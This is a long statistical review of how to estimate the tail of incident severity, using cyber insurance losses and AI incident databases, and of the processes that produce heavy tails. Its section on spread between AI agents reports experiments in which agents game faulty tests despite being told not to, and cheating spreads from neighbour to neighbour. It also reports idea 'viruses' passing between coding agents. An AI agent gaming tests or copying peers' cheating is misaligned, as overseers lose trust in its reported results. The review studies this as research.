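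They could not measure losses directly, because deductibles and policy limits hide part of each loss and some claims were still open. Instead, they counted the organisations that filed claims for each event, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the data. The four events on Johansmeyer's list of catastrophes all ranked in the top ten by this weighted count.

The number of victims is a rough proxy for loss. The largest event by victims was the attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and Henderson and colleagues put its cost at $1 billion. The attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, ranked seventh, but they cite an estimate of $1.02 billion for it. The exponent for losses equals the exponent for victims only if losses rise in proportion to victims, and four catastrophes of similar cost are too few to check whether they do.

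The fitted density exponent was 1.74, so α is 0.74 and an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. (The paper prints 10^(−1.74) in this calculation, but its result of about 0.18 requires 10^(−0.74).) The p-value for the fit was 0.524, well above the 0.1 needed for a plausible Pareto tail.

The comparison with other shapes was inconclusive. Henderson and colleagues resampled their events 10,000 times and refitted the distributions each time. The average R was −0.64 against a lognormal and −0.34 against a Pareto tail with an exponential cutoff. Both values slightly favour the alternative, but neither is statistically significant. They kept the pure Pareto tail partly because they wanted a worst case.

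From each refitted tail, they calculated a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. It equals one divided by the expected number of such events per year.

| Size of event | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as MOVEit | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times MOVEit | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times MOVEit | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 times MOVEit | 474 years | about 1,900 years |

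If an event the size of MOVEit costs $2 billion, the third row implies a loss of at least $200 billion about once every 206 years. For comparison, "Gibrat's Law and the Severity of AI Incidents" cites a 2023 study by Eling, Elvedi and Falco that modelled six extreme cyber scenarios and estimated losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion.

The figure of 206 years is very uncertain, with a standard deviation three times as large, partly because small changes in α have a large effect so far into the tail. If 50 of the events were in the tail, α would have a standard error of about 0.10. Starting from 4.2 years for an event the size of MOVEit, varying α by two standard errors either way would then give between about 50 and 330 years for an event 100 times larger. This range assumes that the tail is Pareto, which it may not be.

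The average return period also makes the risk look smaller than it is. If half of the refitted tails gave a return period of 30 years and the other half gave 382, the average would be 206 years, but the average chance of an event in any one year would be 1 in 56. Insurers set premiums by the annual chance, which a few refits with very long return periods barely affect.

Past losses are an imperfect check on the fit, which implies one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, Johansmeyer's list contains nine such events between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the total losses occurred from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as the CrowdStrike failure, which at $1.7 billion was the most expensive of the four recent catastrophes. Either the risk fell after 2004 or the number of victims is a poor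 guide to cost, and either would undermine a forecast for the next two centuries.

The paper lists no affiliations for its authors, but they probably work in reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers. They had access to thousands of confidential claims, and they urge "other carriers and re-insurers" to repeat the analysis. They also thank David Ross and Simon Welton. The Org's *Envelop Risk* lists executives with both names at that company, which describes itself as a reinsurance underwriting firm specialising in cyber, though this does not prove that the authors work there.

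The paper credits Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker, with guidance that substantially refined its story. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) describes research into how exaggerated fears of cyber war keep capital out of cyber insurance.

People in this industry benefit if investors see cyber risk as insurable, and Henderson and colleagues conclude that it is. They point out that five natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more than $100 billion each. But they chose a pure Pareto tail, which makes the largest losses more likely than either alternative would, so not every decision in the analysis favours their conclusion.

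### The process behind a fitted tail

A good fit does not show what produced the tail. Edwards and colleagues suggest that their lognormal arises because companies grow proportionally and the number of records they hold grows in step. Maillart and Sornette trace their Pareto tail to the sizes of organisations, which proportional growth could also explain. Henderson and colleagues mention two other possibilities: networks of shared suppliers, and self-organised criticality, in which a system moves by itself to a point where small disturbances can set off large cascades. None of these studies followed the same organisations or attacks over time to measure how they grew.

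Events with the same number of victims can also have different histories. CrowdStrike's update reached its customers almost simultaneously, so the number of victims depended on how widely the company's software was used. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, spread from one network to another, and as the news got out, companies it had not yet reached began switching off their computers. When the response strengthens as the harm grows, the distribution of harm should have a thinner tail than it would with a constant stopping rate. Insurers could begin to distinguish the two kinds of event by recording when each victim's losses started.

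## What the records of AI incidents show about severity

Nobody seems to keep records of AI incidents that are comparable to cyber insurers' claims records. The main public records come from news reports, which often describe a harm without measuring it.

### How the records are made

Volunteers supply most of the material in the AI Incident Database by submitting news articles, legal filings and social media posts. Editors decide which submissions describe a distinct incident. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, 4,932 came from only 123 named contributors. Under the database's guide, editors should give each incident one date and a description of about 500 characters, covering what happened, how AI was implicated and who or what it harmed.

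An early set of severity ratings in the AI Incident Database includes 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe incidents. These ratings are a poor guide to the size of the harm because a near miss gets the same rating as actual harm. An incident counts as severe if a few people died or almost died.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is far larger and now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model reads the database's reports and rates the harm from each incident.

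The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. A language model classifies groups of news articles as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

Duplication accounts for part of that difference. The monitor processes articles in a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for the suicide and self-harm cases described at the start and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite accounts, three individual cases remained.

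In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest collection. They started with 683 million news records, mostly in English and Chinese, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these down to 264,776 reports of specific events. Software then grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents.

| Record | Incidents | Who or what sorts the reports | Information about size |
|---|---|---|---|
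| AI Incident Database | about 1,600 | Human editors | Written descriptions |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600, from the same database | A language model | Ratings in 13 categories of harm |
| OECD monitor | 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards | A language model | Type of harm |
| RiskNet | 54,386 | Language models and clustering software | Number of news reports, and a severity label |

### Harms that never reach a record

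An incident has to pass through six stages to enter a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these stages multiply.

More severe incidents are presumably more likely to pass each filter. Suppose that a tenfold increase in severity makes an incident 26% more likely to pass each one. The chance of passing all six then rises in proportion to severity to the power of 0.6. This affects the exponent in the same way as a higher incident rate among larger deployments, so the recorded exponent is α − 0.6, and a true α of 1.2 would appear in the records as 0.6. The distortion ends only at severities where every incident gets recorded.

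But some very large harms barely appear in the records. Mengesha and colleagues also combined usage figures with OpenAI's data to estimate that US users had about 2.4 million harmful conversations involving suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The 2025 estimate is at least 36 times the number of harms they counted in the AI Incident Database for that year. Few of these conversations would make the news on their own, so news-based records could miss the largest harms as well as the smallest.

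### Ratings in place of sizes

MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, publishes a version of the tracker's severity scale with numerical criteria. These are its levels for two of the categories:

| Rating | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or under $10,000 | None, or minor injuries |
| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
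| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion or more | More than 1 million deaths |

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) adapted this scale for a survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but they raised it to $100 billion after a pilot study suggested that the threshold was too low. The tracker's own cut-offs may therefore differ from those in the table. They did not extend the level below, so a loss of $50 billion has no rating on the adapted scale.

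*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed an export of the tracker from 10 June 2026, which contained 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 ("negligible") and 10 had a rating of 5. Most of the 1,166 probably involved no financial loss, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* counts incidents with no reported harm of that type as "negligible".

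Some harms do not fit such a scale well. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar scale to the non-consensual deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The episode scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores into a higher rating. The rating also depends on what counts as one incident. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single image might rate 2 or 3, while millions of images together would rate 4 or 5.

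### Measuring concentration without sizes

The tracker rates each category of harm three times, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model infers from the description. Giudici and colleagues treat these ratings as ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 3 but not by any particular amount, and analyse them in two ways.

Each category has a separate score for each of the three kinds of rating. The score is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of the rating. Among direct harms, malicious content scores highest, at 0.3588, and environmental damage lowest, at 0.2499.

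If straight lines connect the plotted points, this area equals (average rating + ½)/6. The score therefore treats the steps between ratings as equal, which Giudici and colleagues wanted to avoid. If every incident had a rating of 1, the score would be 0.25, almost exactly the published figure for environmental damage.

Their main analysis extends the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to cover all three kinds of rating. For each category of harm, they count the incidents at each rating in a table with five rows, for ratings 1 to 5, and three columns, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then measure how unequal the rows are. Environmental damage has the highest value, at 0.4612, and malicious content the lowest, at 0.3592. This ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking for direct harms.

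The index measures how incidents are spread across the severity ratings, regardless of how severe those ratings are. If all the incidents had the same rating, the index would be 0.4619, whether that rating was negligible or catastrophic. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident has had a direct environmental rating above negligible. So environmental damage leads the ranking because the tracker has recorded almost none of it. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity, but suggest that the leading categories may deserve a closer look when people set priorities.

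Neither measure can give a tail exponent, because α depends on the ratios between sizes. Suppose a third of the incidents that reach each level also reach the next one. The ordinal measures are the same whether each level starts at 10 or 100 times the loss of the level below, but α is 0.48 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

### Treating ratings as loss brackets

Numerical criteria supply the missing ratios. With the original $10 billion cut-off, the financial levels begin at $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, each 100 times the one before. If losses above $10,000 have a Pareto tail, an incident that reaches one level has the same chance of reaching the next, whatever the level:

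q = 100^(−α)

The maximum likelihood estimate of q is the number of times an incident moved up a level, divided by the number of times one could have. At α = 1, using brackets this wide instead of exact losses only about doubles the standard error.

For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues give the number of incidents only at ratings 1 and 5, but their score is enough to estimate q. A score of 0.3063 implies an average rating of 1.338, so the 1,498 ratings add up to 2,004. Ratings of 1 contribute 1,166 to this total and ratings of 5 contribute 50, which leaves 788 for the other 322 incidents.

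The export also allows a rating of 0, but few incidents seem to have one. If none of the 322 do, each has a rating of 2, 3 or 4. They moved up from level 2 a total of 788 − 2 × 322 = 144 times, and each eventually stopped. The ten incidents with a rating of 5 moved up three times each. Therefore

q = (144 + 30) / (144 + 30 + 322) = 0.35

and α is about 0.23. Random variation alone would give this estimate a standard error of only about 0.01.

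However, an α this low is not believable. It would mean that more than a third of the incidents that cost over $10,000 also cost over $1 million. The ten most expensive incidents would have cost at least $10 billion each, several times as much as the CrowdStrike failure. The model may have counted falls in share prices, damages claimed in lawsuits or losses across a whole industry.

Errors in the ratings are another likely cause. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the tracker's creator estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had severity ratings that differed from a human's by one or two points. On the financial scale, one point is a factor of 100.

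Even a few such errors can distort the estimate of α. Suppose the true α is 1 and 332 incidents cost more than $10,000. Only about three of them would exceed $1 million. If the model rated one incident in ten a point too high, about 33 more would appear to exceed $1 million, and the estimate of α would fall to about 0.5. Ratings that were too low would not cancel this out, because there are so few large losses to underrate.

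The tool has changed since Mylius made that estimate. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now states that the tool agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the study. That level of agreement may be good enough for sorting incidents by type, but to estimate α, somebody would need to check the highest ratings one by one and replace them with actual losses. Only ten incidents are rated 5 for direct financial harm, so this would not take long.

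### Numbers of people

The June export also has fields for the number of people involved, and using these fields could avoid the problem of brackets. Giudici and colleagues mention them but do not use them, and nobody appears to have published how many incidents have them filled in.

The tracker has also used coarser counts of people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Number of People Affected* charted medium- and high-severity incidents that harmed people or exposed them to risk, using cut-offs of more than 1,000 and more than 1 million people. Two cut-offs are enough to calculate an α assuming a Pareto tail, but not to check that assumption, because any two points lie on a straight line. The counts also include people who were only exposed to a risk, who belong in a measure of footprint rather than severity.

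There is no evidence yet that the fields are complete enough to fit a severity distribution. To find out, someone would have to count the filled-in rows, separate people harmed from people exposed, and check whether small incidents are more likely to have missing numbers. If they are, the tail would look too heavy even in a large dataset.

The ratings for physical harm are not a good substitute. In the June export, a 2018 aeroplane accident has a direct physical rating of 4. That level covers 100 to 1 million casualties in MIT FutureTech's version of the scale, but no aeroplane carries 1,000 people.

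### RiskNet's exponent and press coverage

RiskNet reports the only published tail exponent from a large collection of AI incidents, but the exponent describes how much news coverage incidents received. Zhang and colleagues grouped reports into 54,386 clusters, each of which should correspond to one incident. The average cluster had 4.87 reports, nearly 30% had only one, and the largest had 151. The paper fits a power law to the tail of these counts and gets an exponent of about 2.53.

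It is unclear whether the reported exponent, 2.53, is that of the density or the survival function. If it is the density exponent, α is 1.53. But the number appears beside a plot of the survival function, which could mean that α is 2.53. A cluster ten times larger would be 34 times rarer in the first case and 339 times rarer in the second.

Neither value of α fits the largest clusters. About 1,900 clusters (3.5%) have more than 20 reports. If a power law held above that size, almost 90 clusters should have more than 151 reports at α = 1.53, and about a dozen at α = 2.53. No cluster has that many. Zhang and colleagues describe the distribution as truncated.

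The method of grouping reports may explain why. For each report, the software searches for similar ones by full text and by a summary of the event, and keeps the best 150 matches from each search. A second model then classifies each pair as describing the same incident or not. A report can join a cluster only if it matches every report already in it.

This rule becomes harder to satisfy as a cluster grows. The 150th report must match all 149 others, so one missed pair is enough to keep it out, and in tests the model missed 18% of the pairs that belonged together. In a test on 351 known incidents, the software produced 476 clusters, so it tended to split incidents up. The limit on matches may also have capped cluster size. If both searches return the same 150 reports, no cluster can have more than 151, the size of the largest one.

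A looser rule had the opposite problem. When Zhang and colleagues let reports join a cluster through a chain of matches, more than 260,000 of them merged into a single cluster. Depending on the rule, the largest "incident" therefore contains anywhere from 151 reports to nearly the whole collection.

Even with perfect grouping, the exponent would measure news coverage rather than harm. Fortune and CBS News covered the false murder tip from Anthropic's model even though a spam filter had caught it. A faulty credit-scoring model, meanwhile, could harm thousands of people without appearing in the news. If coverage reliably rose as the square root of harm, a coverage exponent of 1.53 would imply a severity exponent of about 0.77. But nobody appears to have measured that relationship for AI incidents, and fame, novelty and language probably affect coverage too.

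RiskNet also sorts incidents into the four risk levels of the EU AI Act, but these mostly depend on what a system is for, not how much harm it did. On test data, the model that Zhang and colleagues used to label the full collection assigned the right risk level only 54% of the time.

### Losses with a published size

No one appears to have published a fit of the tail of AI losses, whether in dollars, deaths or people affected, but figures exist for individual incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a financial scam that used AI to steal $25.6 million. The table lists this scam with other harms from AI and automated systems, which vary widely in size and in the units used to measure them.

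| Event | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two suicides in 2024 after conversations with chatbots | 1 death each | Mengesha and colleagues |
| Warehouse accident, 2018 | Physical rating of 2: injuries, no deaths | Giudici and colleagues |
| Aeroplane accident, 2018 | Physical rating of 4: 100 casualties or more | Giudici and colleagues |
| AI-assisted financial scam | $25.6 million | Wei and Heim |
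| Deepfakes made with Grok | 6,700 images an hour at the peak | Gomez and colleagues |
| Harmful chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm, US, 2025 | About 4 million (estimate) | Mengesha and colleagues |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | $1 trillion of stock value | Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues |

Only two of these figures are in dollars. The Flash Crash figure is about 39,000 times larger than the scam's, but it measures a brief fall in share prices, whereas the scam's victim paid the money to criminals.

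Even a longer list in a single unit would be useless for estimating α if someone had picked the entries by hand. Suppose an author wants to show the full range of losses and chooses one at 10 times the threshold, one at 100 times, and so on up to 100,000 times. The Hill estimator gives α = 0.14 for this list, whatever the true distribution, because the author chose as many huge losses as moderate ones. A list of only famous disasters has a similar problem. The estimator needs every loss above the threshold, or at least a sample in which large losses are no more likely to appear than small ones.

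Some existing records come closer to measuring severity. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues count these filings among the few direct measurements of harm. But most crashes can injure only a few people, so these data would be of little use for studying failures that affect many vehicles or products at once. Lawsuits cover a wider range of harms, but the damages plaintiffs claim can be far from what courts award, and settlements are often secret. Companies record how long service outages last, but measuring their severity would also require knowing how many customers were affected and what the outage cost them.

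Financial companies might be able to supply actual costs. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* describes a preliminary framework for costing AI incidents in US finance, developed with the technology company HCLTech. The consultancy searched the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. Companies have to disclose only what matters to investors, so small losses at large companies would probably be missing.

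Mandatory reporting could provide better data if the threshold is low enough. California's SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues contrast these with the EU's rules for technology failures at financial companies, whose thresholds include €100,000 in losses and 100,000 affected clients. Those rules also require companies to combine incidents that share a root cause, so one large failure would not appear as many small ones.

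The difference in thresholds matters a great deal for estimating a tail, because at α = 1, roughly 10,000 times as many incidents exceed €100,000 as exceed $1 billion. Researchers would also need access to the reports, and Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law does not require anyone to publish them.

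## Other processes that produce heavy tails

If better records show a Pareto tail in AI incident severities, several processes other than proportional growth could have produced it. A few of them can produce the same exponent as a harm that grows until somebody stops it, so the exponent alone cannot identify the cause.

### Crossing a threshold

Perrier models an AI system that depends on a control parameter, which might be the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. The system stays near a safe state and does no damage while the parameter is below a critical value, but jumps to a different state and causes damage when the parameter rises above it. The parameter fluctuates at random, so it sometimes crosses the critical value.

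Let z be the amount by which the parameter exceeds that value. Perrier assumes that the damage is proportional to a power of z, and the sign of the exponent matters a great deal.

If damage rises with z, the model gives damage a heavy tail only if z already has one. In Perrier's main example, the system's displacement grows as √z. If damage is the square of the displacement, it is proportional to z and has the same tail. An exponential z then gives exponential damage, which has a thin tail, and a bounded z gives bounded damage.

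If damage is instead proportional to z^(−k), with k positive, it becomes enormous just past the threshold. Damage exceeds x only if z is between 0 and about x^(−1/k). The chance of landing in such a short interval is roughly proportional to its length, so

Pr(damage > x) ∝ x^(−1/k)

and α = 1/k. This is a true Pareto tail, and it requires only that the parameter has some chance of landing just past the threshold. Newman describes the same mechanism for any quantity that is the reciprocal of something that can come close to zero.

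Perrier's proof combines the two cases. It assumes that z shrinks towards zero as damage grows, but z grows with damage in the final formula. The Pareto tail therefore follows only if damage is worst just past the threshold, which is an odd assumption for most AI failures. Overload may be an exception. In simple queueing models, the average backlog is inversely proportional to spare capacity when little is left, so a team that reviews AI outputs could fall very far behind when it is working near capacity.

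Perrier uses no incident data and does not specify the control parameter. Testing the model would require choosing a parameter and recording its value at each incident. If the largest harms happened close to one critical value, that would favour a threshold over proportional growth. An ordinary tipping point, with a jump of a fixed size, would produce a cluster of similar severities and no Pareto tail.

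### Cascades of failures

One failure can also trigger others, for example when an AI agent's faulty output becomes another agent's input. In the simplest model, called a branching process, each failure independently triggers a random number of new ones, m on average. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied this process in the nineteenth century to understand why prominent families died out. Michio Otsuka reinvented it in the 1970s as a model of earthquakes (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012, *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*).

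The average number of new failures in generation t is m^t. If m is below 1, the average total across all generations is 1/(1 − m), which is ten failures when m is 0.9. If m is 1, every cascade eventually dies out, but the average total is infinite.

We can find the distribution of totals by supposing that each failure triggers either two more or none, with equal probability, so that m = 1. We keep a list of failures whose consequences are still unknown, starting with one entry. Checking an entry removes it and adds either two new entries or none, so each check is like a fair coin toss that makes the list one entry longer or shorter. The cascade ends when the list is empty, and its total size is the number of tosses.

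The problem is now to find how long a random walk takes to fall from 1 to 0. By a symmetry argument, the chance that it has not done so after an even number of tosses n equals the chance that an unrestricted walk is back exactly where it started. An unrestricted walk typically wanders about √n steps away, so its chance of being at any one nearby position is proportional to 1/√n. More exactly,

Pr(total > n) ≈ √(2/(πn)) ≈ 0.8/√n

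and α = 1/2. Newman derives the same exponent for a gambler who plays until the money runs out. Other rules for how many failures each one triggers also give α = 1/2, provided that m is 1 and the number triggered does not vary too widely.

When m is below 1, the tail has an exponential cut-off. If each failure still triggers either two more or none, the cut-off lies at around 2/(1 − m)² failures.

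| Average number triggered, m | More than 100 failures | More than 1,000 | More than 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 55 | about 1 in 69,000 | effectively never |
| 0.99 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 60 | about 1 in 590 |
| 1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 125 |

When m is above 1, some cascades stop only after running out of systems to affect. At m = 1.1, about 18% do. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) shows that cascades are then either small or nearly total, with almost none in between.

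A long Pareto tail therefore requires m to be very close to 1, and there is no obvious reason why it would be. For power grids, Kornbluth and colleagues suggest that m could end up just below 1 because companies want to prevent huge blackouts but accept smaller ones to save money. AI developers might make a similar compromise by adding agents and cutting supervision until failures become too expensive, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

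An α other than 1/2 would not rule out a cascade either. *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011) explains that real systems in two or three dimensions have different exponents from the simple branching process. The speed of a cascade also affects its size. When Kornbluth and colleagues simulated the western US grid, the typical largest blackout took out about 40% of the lines if overloaded lines failed all at once, but only 6% if they failed one at a time.

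### Does misbehaviour spread between AI agents?

Cheating can spread between AI agents, at least in experiments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass, and instructed them not to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

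These networks did not each contain a single cascade. Each had 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, so 11% is about 21 agents. Only about six could have seen the planted cheat, so most of the early cheaters must have started on their own. The experiment also could not have revealed a Pareto tail, because it had only 12 networks, each with at most 256 cheaters.

It does suggest that m depends heavily on the model and the task. In a separate experiment, adding one accepted cheat to a record of teammates' work raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

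Other experiments found that spread is easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed ideas that encourage agents to pass them on. The ideas could take over small teams of coding agents, but they often failed at the second hop, when an agent that had picked one up had to persuade others. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions almost stopped them.

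*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) connects such results to the branching process. In its model, m is the number of agents that one misbehaving agent reaches before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each copies it. If an agent reaches ten others and each has a one-in-ten chance of copying it, m is 1. The paper does not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade.

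In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) measured the sizes of cascades among up to 512 agents, though the cascades were of delegated tasks, revisions and disagreements rather than harm. A power law with an exponential cut-off fitted better than a lognormal. The density exponents ranged from 2.16 to 2.71, so α was between 1.16 and 1.71, well above 1/2. When Venkatesh and Cui separated the data by task and network, the cut-offs were at 4 to 61 events. The tails began at about 3 to 5 events, so even the longest power-law range covered little more than a factor of ten.

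One explanation attributes the heavy tails in these cascades partly to branching and partly to agents' preference for building on claims that have already attracted attention, which resembles Simon's model. If both mechanisms can explain cascades that researchers recorded step by step, a list of final severities is unlikely to be enough to tell the mechanisms apart.

Better data could distinguish a cascade from proportional growth in two ways. The more direct is to record which failure triggered which, and so estimate m, the average number of further failures each failure triggers. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) does this for blackouts, where m is below one, and notes that estimating such parameters takes much less data than observing the distribution of totals.

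The other way is to compare how volatile percentage growth is at different sizes. Each active failure in a branching process triggers its own successors, so percentage growth becomes less volatile as the cascade gets larger. This also happens in Simon's model, but not under Gibrat's law.

### Copies that fail together

A flaw in a widely used model can harm all its users without spreading from one to another. Suppose that each of 1,000 products has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten fail each year, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in 10 million. If they all rely on one model that has a 1% chance of failing, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 fail in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99.

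When an incident harms everyone who relies on a shared base at once, its severity immediately matches the size of that base. As in the simplest exposure model, severities then have the same α as the sizes of the bases. Proportional growth may still explain the tail, but that growth took place in deployments, over the years before the incident. A faster response can thin the tail when harm spreads, but not when it happens all at once. If only three providers' models underlie most products, the largest incidents will come in about three sizes, and the survival function will look more like a staircase than a line.

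Simultaneous failures can look like contagion. Wu and colleagues point out that when many agents start behaving in the same way, they may have influenced one another or received the same inputs. In Vaid's experiments, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 cases when they had neither that sentence nor teammates' work to copy. Putting the same sentence in every agent's instructions could therefore produce widespread cheating even if the agents never communicated.

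As with CrowdStrike and NotPetya, the start time of each victim's losses would help to separate the two explanations. Some shared flaws take longer to appear, though, because each copy fails only when a user happens to trigger the flaw. If 10% of the copies still working fail each day, new failures peak on the first day and then decline, whereas a harm that spreads exponentially has few victims at first and more new victims each day. Checking copies that had no contact with the others would also help, since a shared flaw should affect them too.

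### Several independent factors

The severity of an incident may be the product of several factors, such as how many people use the system, what share of them see the bad output, what share of those act on it, and how badly it hurts each of them. With enough independent factors, severity is roughly lognormal for the same reason it is under repeated proportional growth, even if nothing grows during the incident.

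Even a few simple factors can produce what looks like a heavy tail. For example, five things might each have a 1 in 5 chance of going wrong, and each one that does might multiply the harm by ten.

| Harm, in multiples of the smallest | Chance of at least this much |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 in 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 17 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 149 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,125 |

The slope corresponds to an α of about 0.4 for harms 10 to 100 times the smallest, and about 1.3 for harms from 10,000 times the smallest up to the maximum of 100,000 times. A researcher with only a few dozen incidents would see just the shallow part and could greatly overestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

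Because of Breiman's lemma, the lognormal result requires every factor, including the number of users, to have a thinner tail than a Pareto distribution.

A one-off product and proportional growth with no stabilising condition both lead to a lognormal, so final severities alone cannot distinguish them, but incident durations could. Under proportional growth, the standard deviation of log severity rises with the square root of time, so it should be twice as large among incidents that lasted four times as long. If severity is a one-off product, there is no reason to expect this pattern.

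### Mixtures of different scales

A heavy tail can also appear when researchers combine several kinds of incident, none of which has a heavy tail. This can happen when the severities of each kind follow an exponential distribution, and each kind is 100 times as severe on average as the one before but ten times rarer.

| Kind of incident | Share of incidents | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 |
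| B | 9% | 100 |
| C | 0.9% | 10,000 |
| D | 0.09% | 1,000,000 |

An incident has about a 1 in 23 chance of exceeding 100 and about a 1 in 240 chance of exceeding 10,000. A hundredfold rise in severity makes incidents about ten times rarer, just as in a Pareto tail with α = 1/2. But no kind is larger than D, so the chance of exceeding 10 million is only about 1 in 24 million, whereas a Pareto tail would continue at the same rate.

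With a continuous range of scales, the tail can be exactly Pareto. If a kind of incident has mean severity θ, its chance of exceeding x is e^(−x/θ). Let r = 1/θ vary between kinds, with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1. Averaging over r gives

Pr(S > x) = E[e^(−rx)] = 1/(1 + x)

which has α = 1 for large x. The tail comes entirely from kinds of incident with r close to zero, so this is another case of a reciprocal producing a power law. (The random-age model is also a mixture, in which the ages of deployments supply the different scales.)

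To test for a mixture, researchers could sort incidents by kind and fit each group separately. The tail should get much thinner within each group if a mixture caused it, but remain if proportional growth did. The groups need to be based on facts known before the harm, such as the type of system and how people used it, because sorting incidents into "minor" and "major" would thin the tail within the minor group whatever had caused it.

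### Data that could separate the explanations

Repeated measurements of each harm, which a test of Gibrat's law needs anyway, would also help to rule out several of the alternatives.

| Process | Tail of severity | Observation that would favour it over proportional growth within incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossing | Pareto if damage is unlimited just past the threshold; otherwise depends on the control parameter | The worst harms occur close to one critical value of the parameter |
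| Cascade | α = 1/2 in the simplest case if m = 1; exponential cut-off if m < 1; a separate group of near-total failures if m > 1 | Failures follow contacts, and percentage growth is less volatile in larger cascades |
| Copies failing together | Same as the sizes of the shared bases, with steps if there are few | Losses start at the same time, even among copies with no contact |
| One-off product of factors | Roughly lognormal | The spread of log severity does not increase with duration |
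| Mixture of scales | Can be Pareto across the range of scales | The tail becomes much thinner within each kind of incident |

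## Why the tail exponent may change over time

An exponent α fitted to the incidents of 2026 will describe those of 2030 only if the distribution is stationary, which is doubtful for AI. But incidents can get worse without a change in α, because the scale of the distribution or the number of incidents can also grow.

### More harm with the same exponent

Suppose every incident becomes twice as harmful, perhaps because each AI agent now controls twice as much money. An incident exceeds x after the change if it would have exceeded x/2 before it. For sizes above 2x₀, therefore,

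Pr(S > x) = (2x₀/x)^α = 2^α × (x₀/x)^α

If every incident doubled in size, the tail would shift to the right on logarithmic axes and keep its slope. At α = 1.17, incidents above any given large size would become 2.25 times as common. A fall in α would instead increase the frequency of larger incidents by a larger factor.

| Size, as a multiple of the old threshold | Chance before | If every harm doubles | If α falls from 1.17 to 1 |
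|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 219 | 1 in 97 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 48,000 | about 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 4.7 million | 1 in 1 million |

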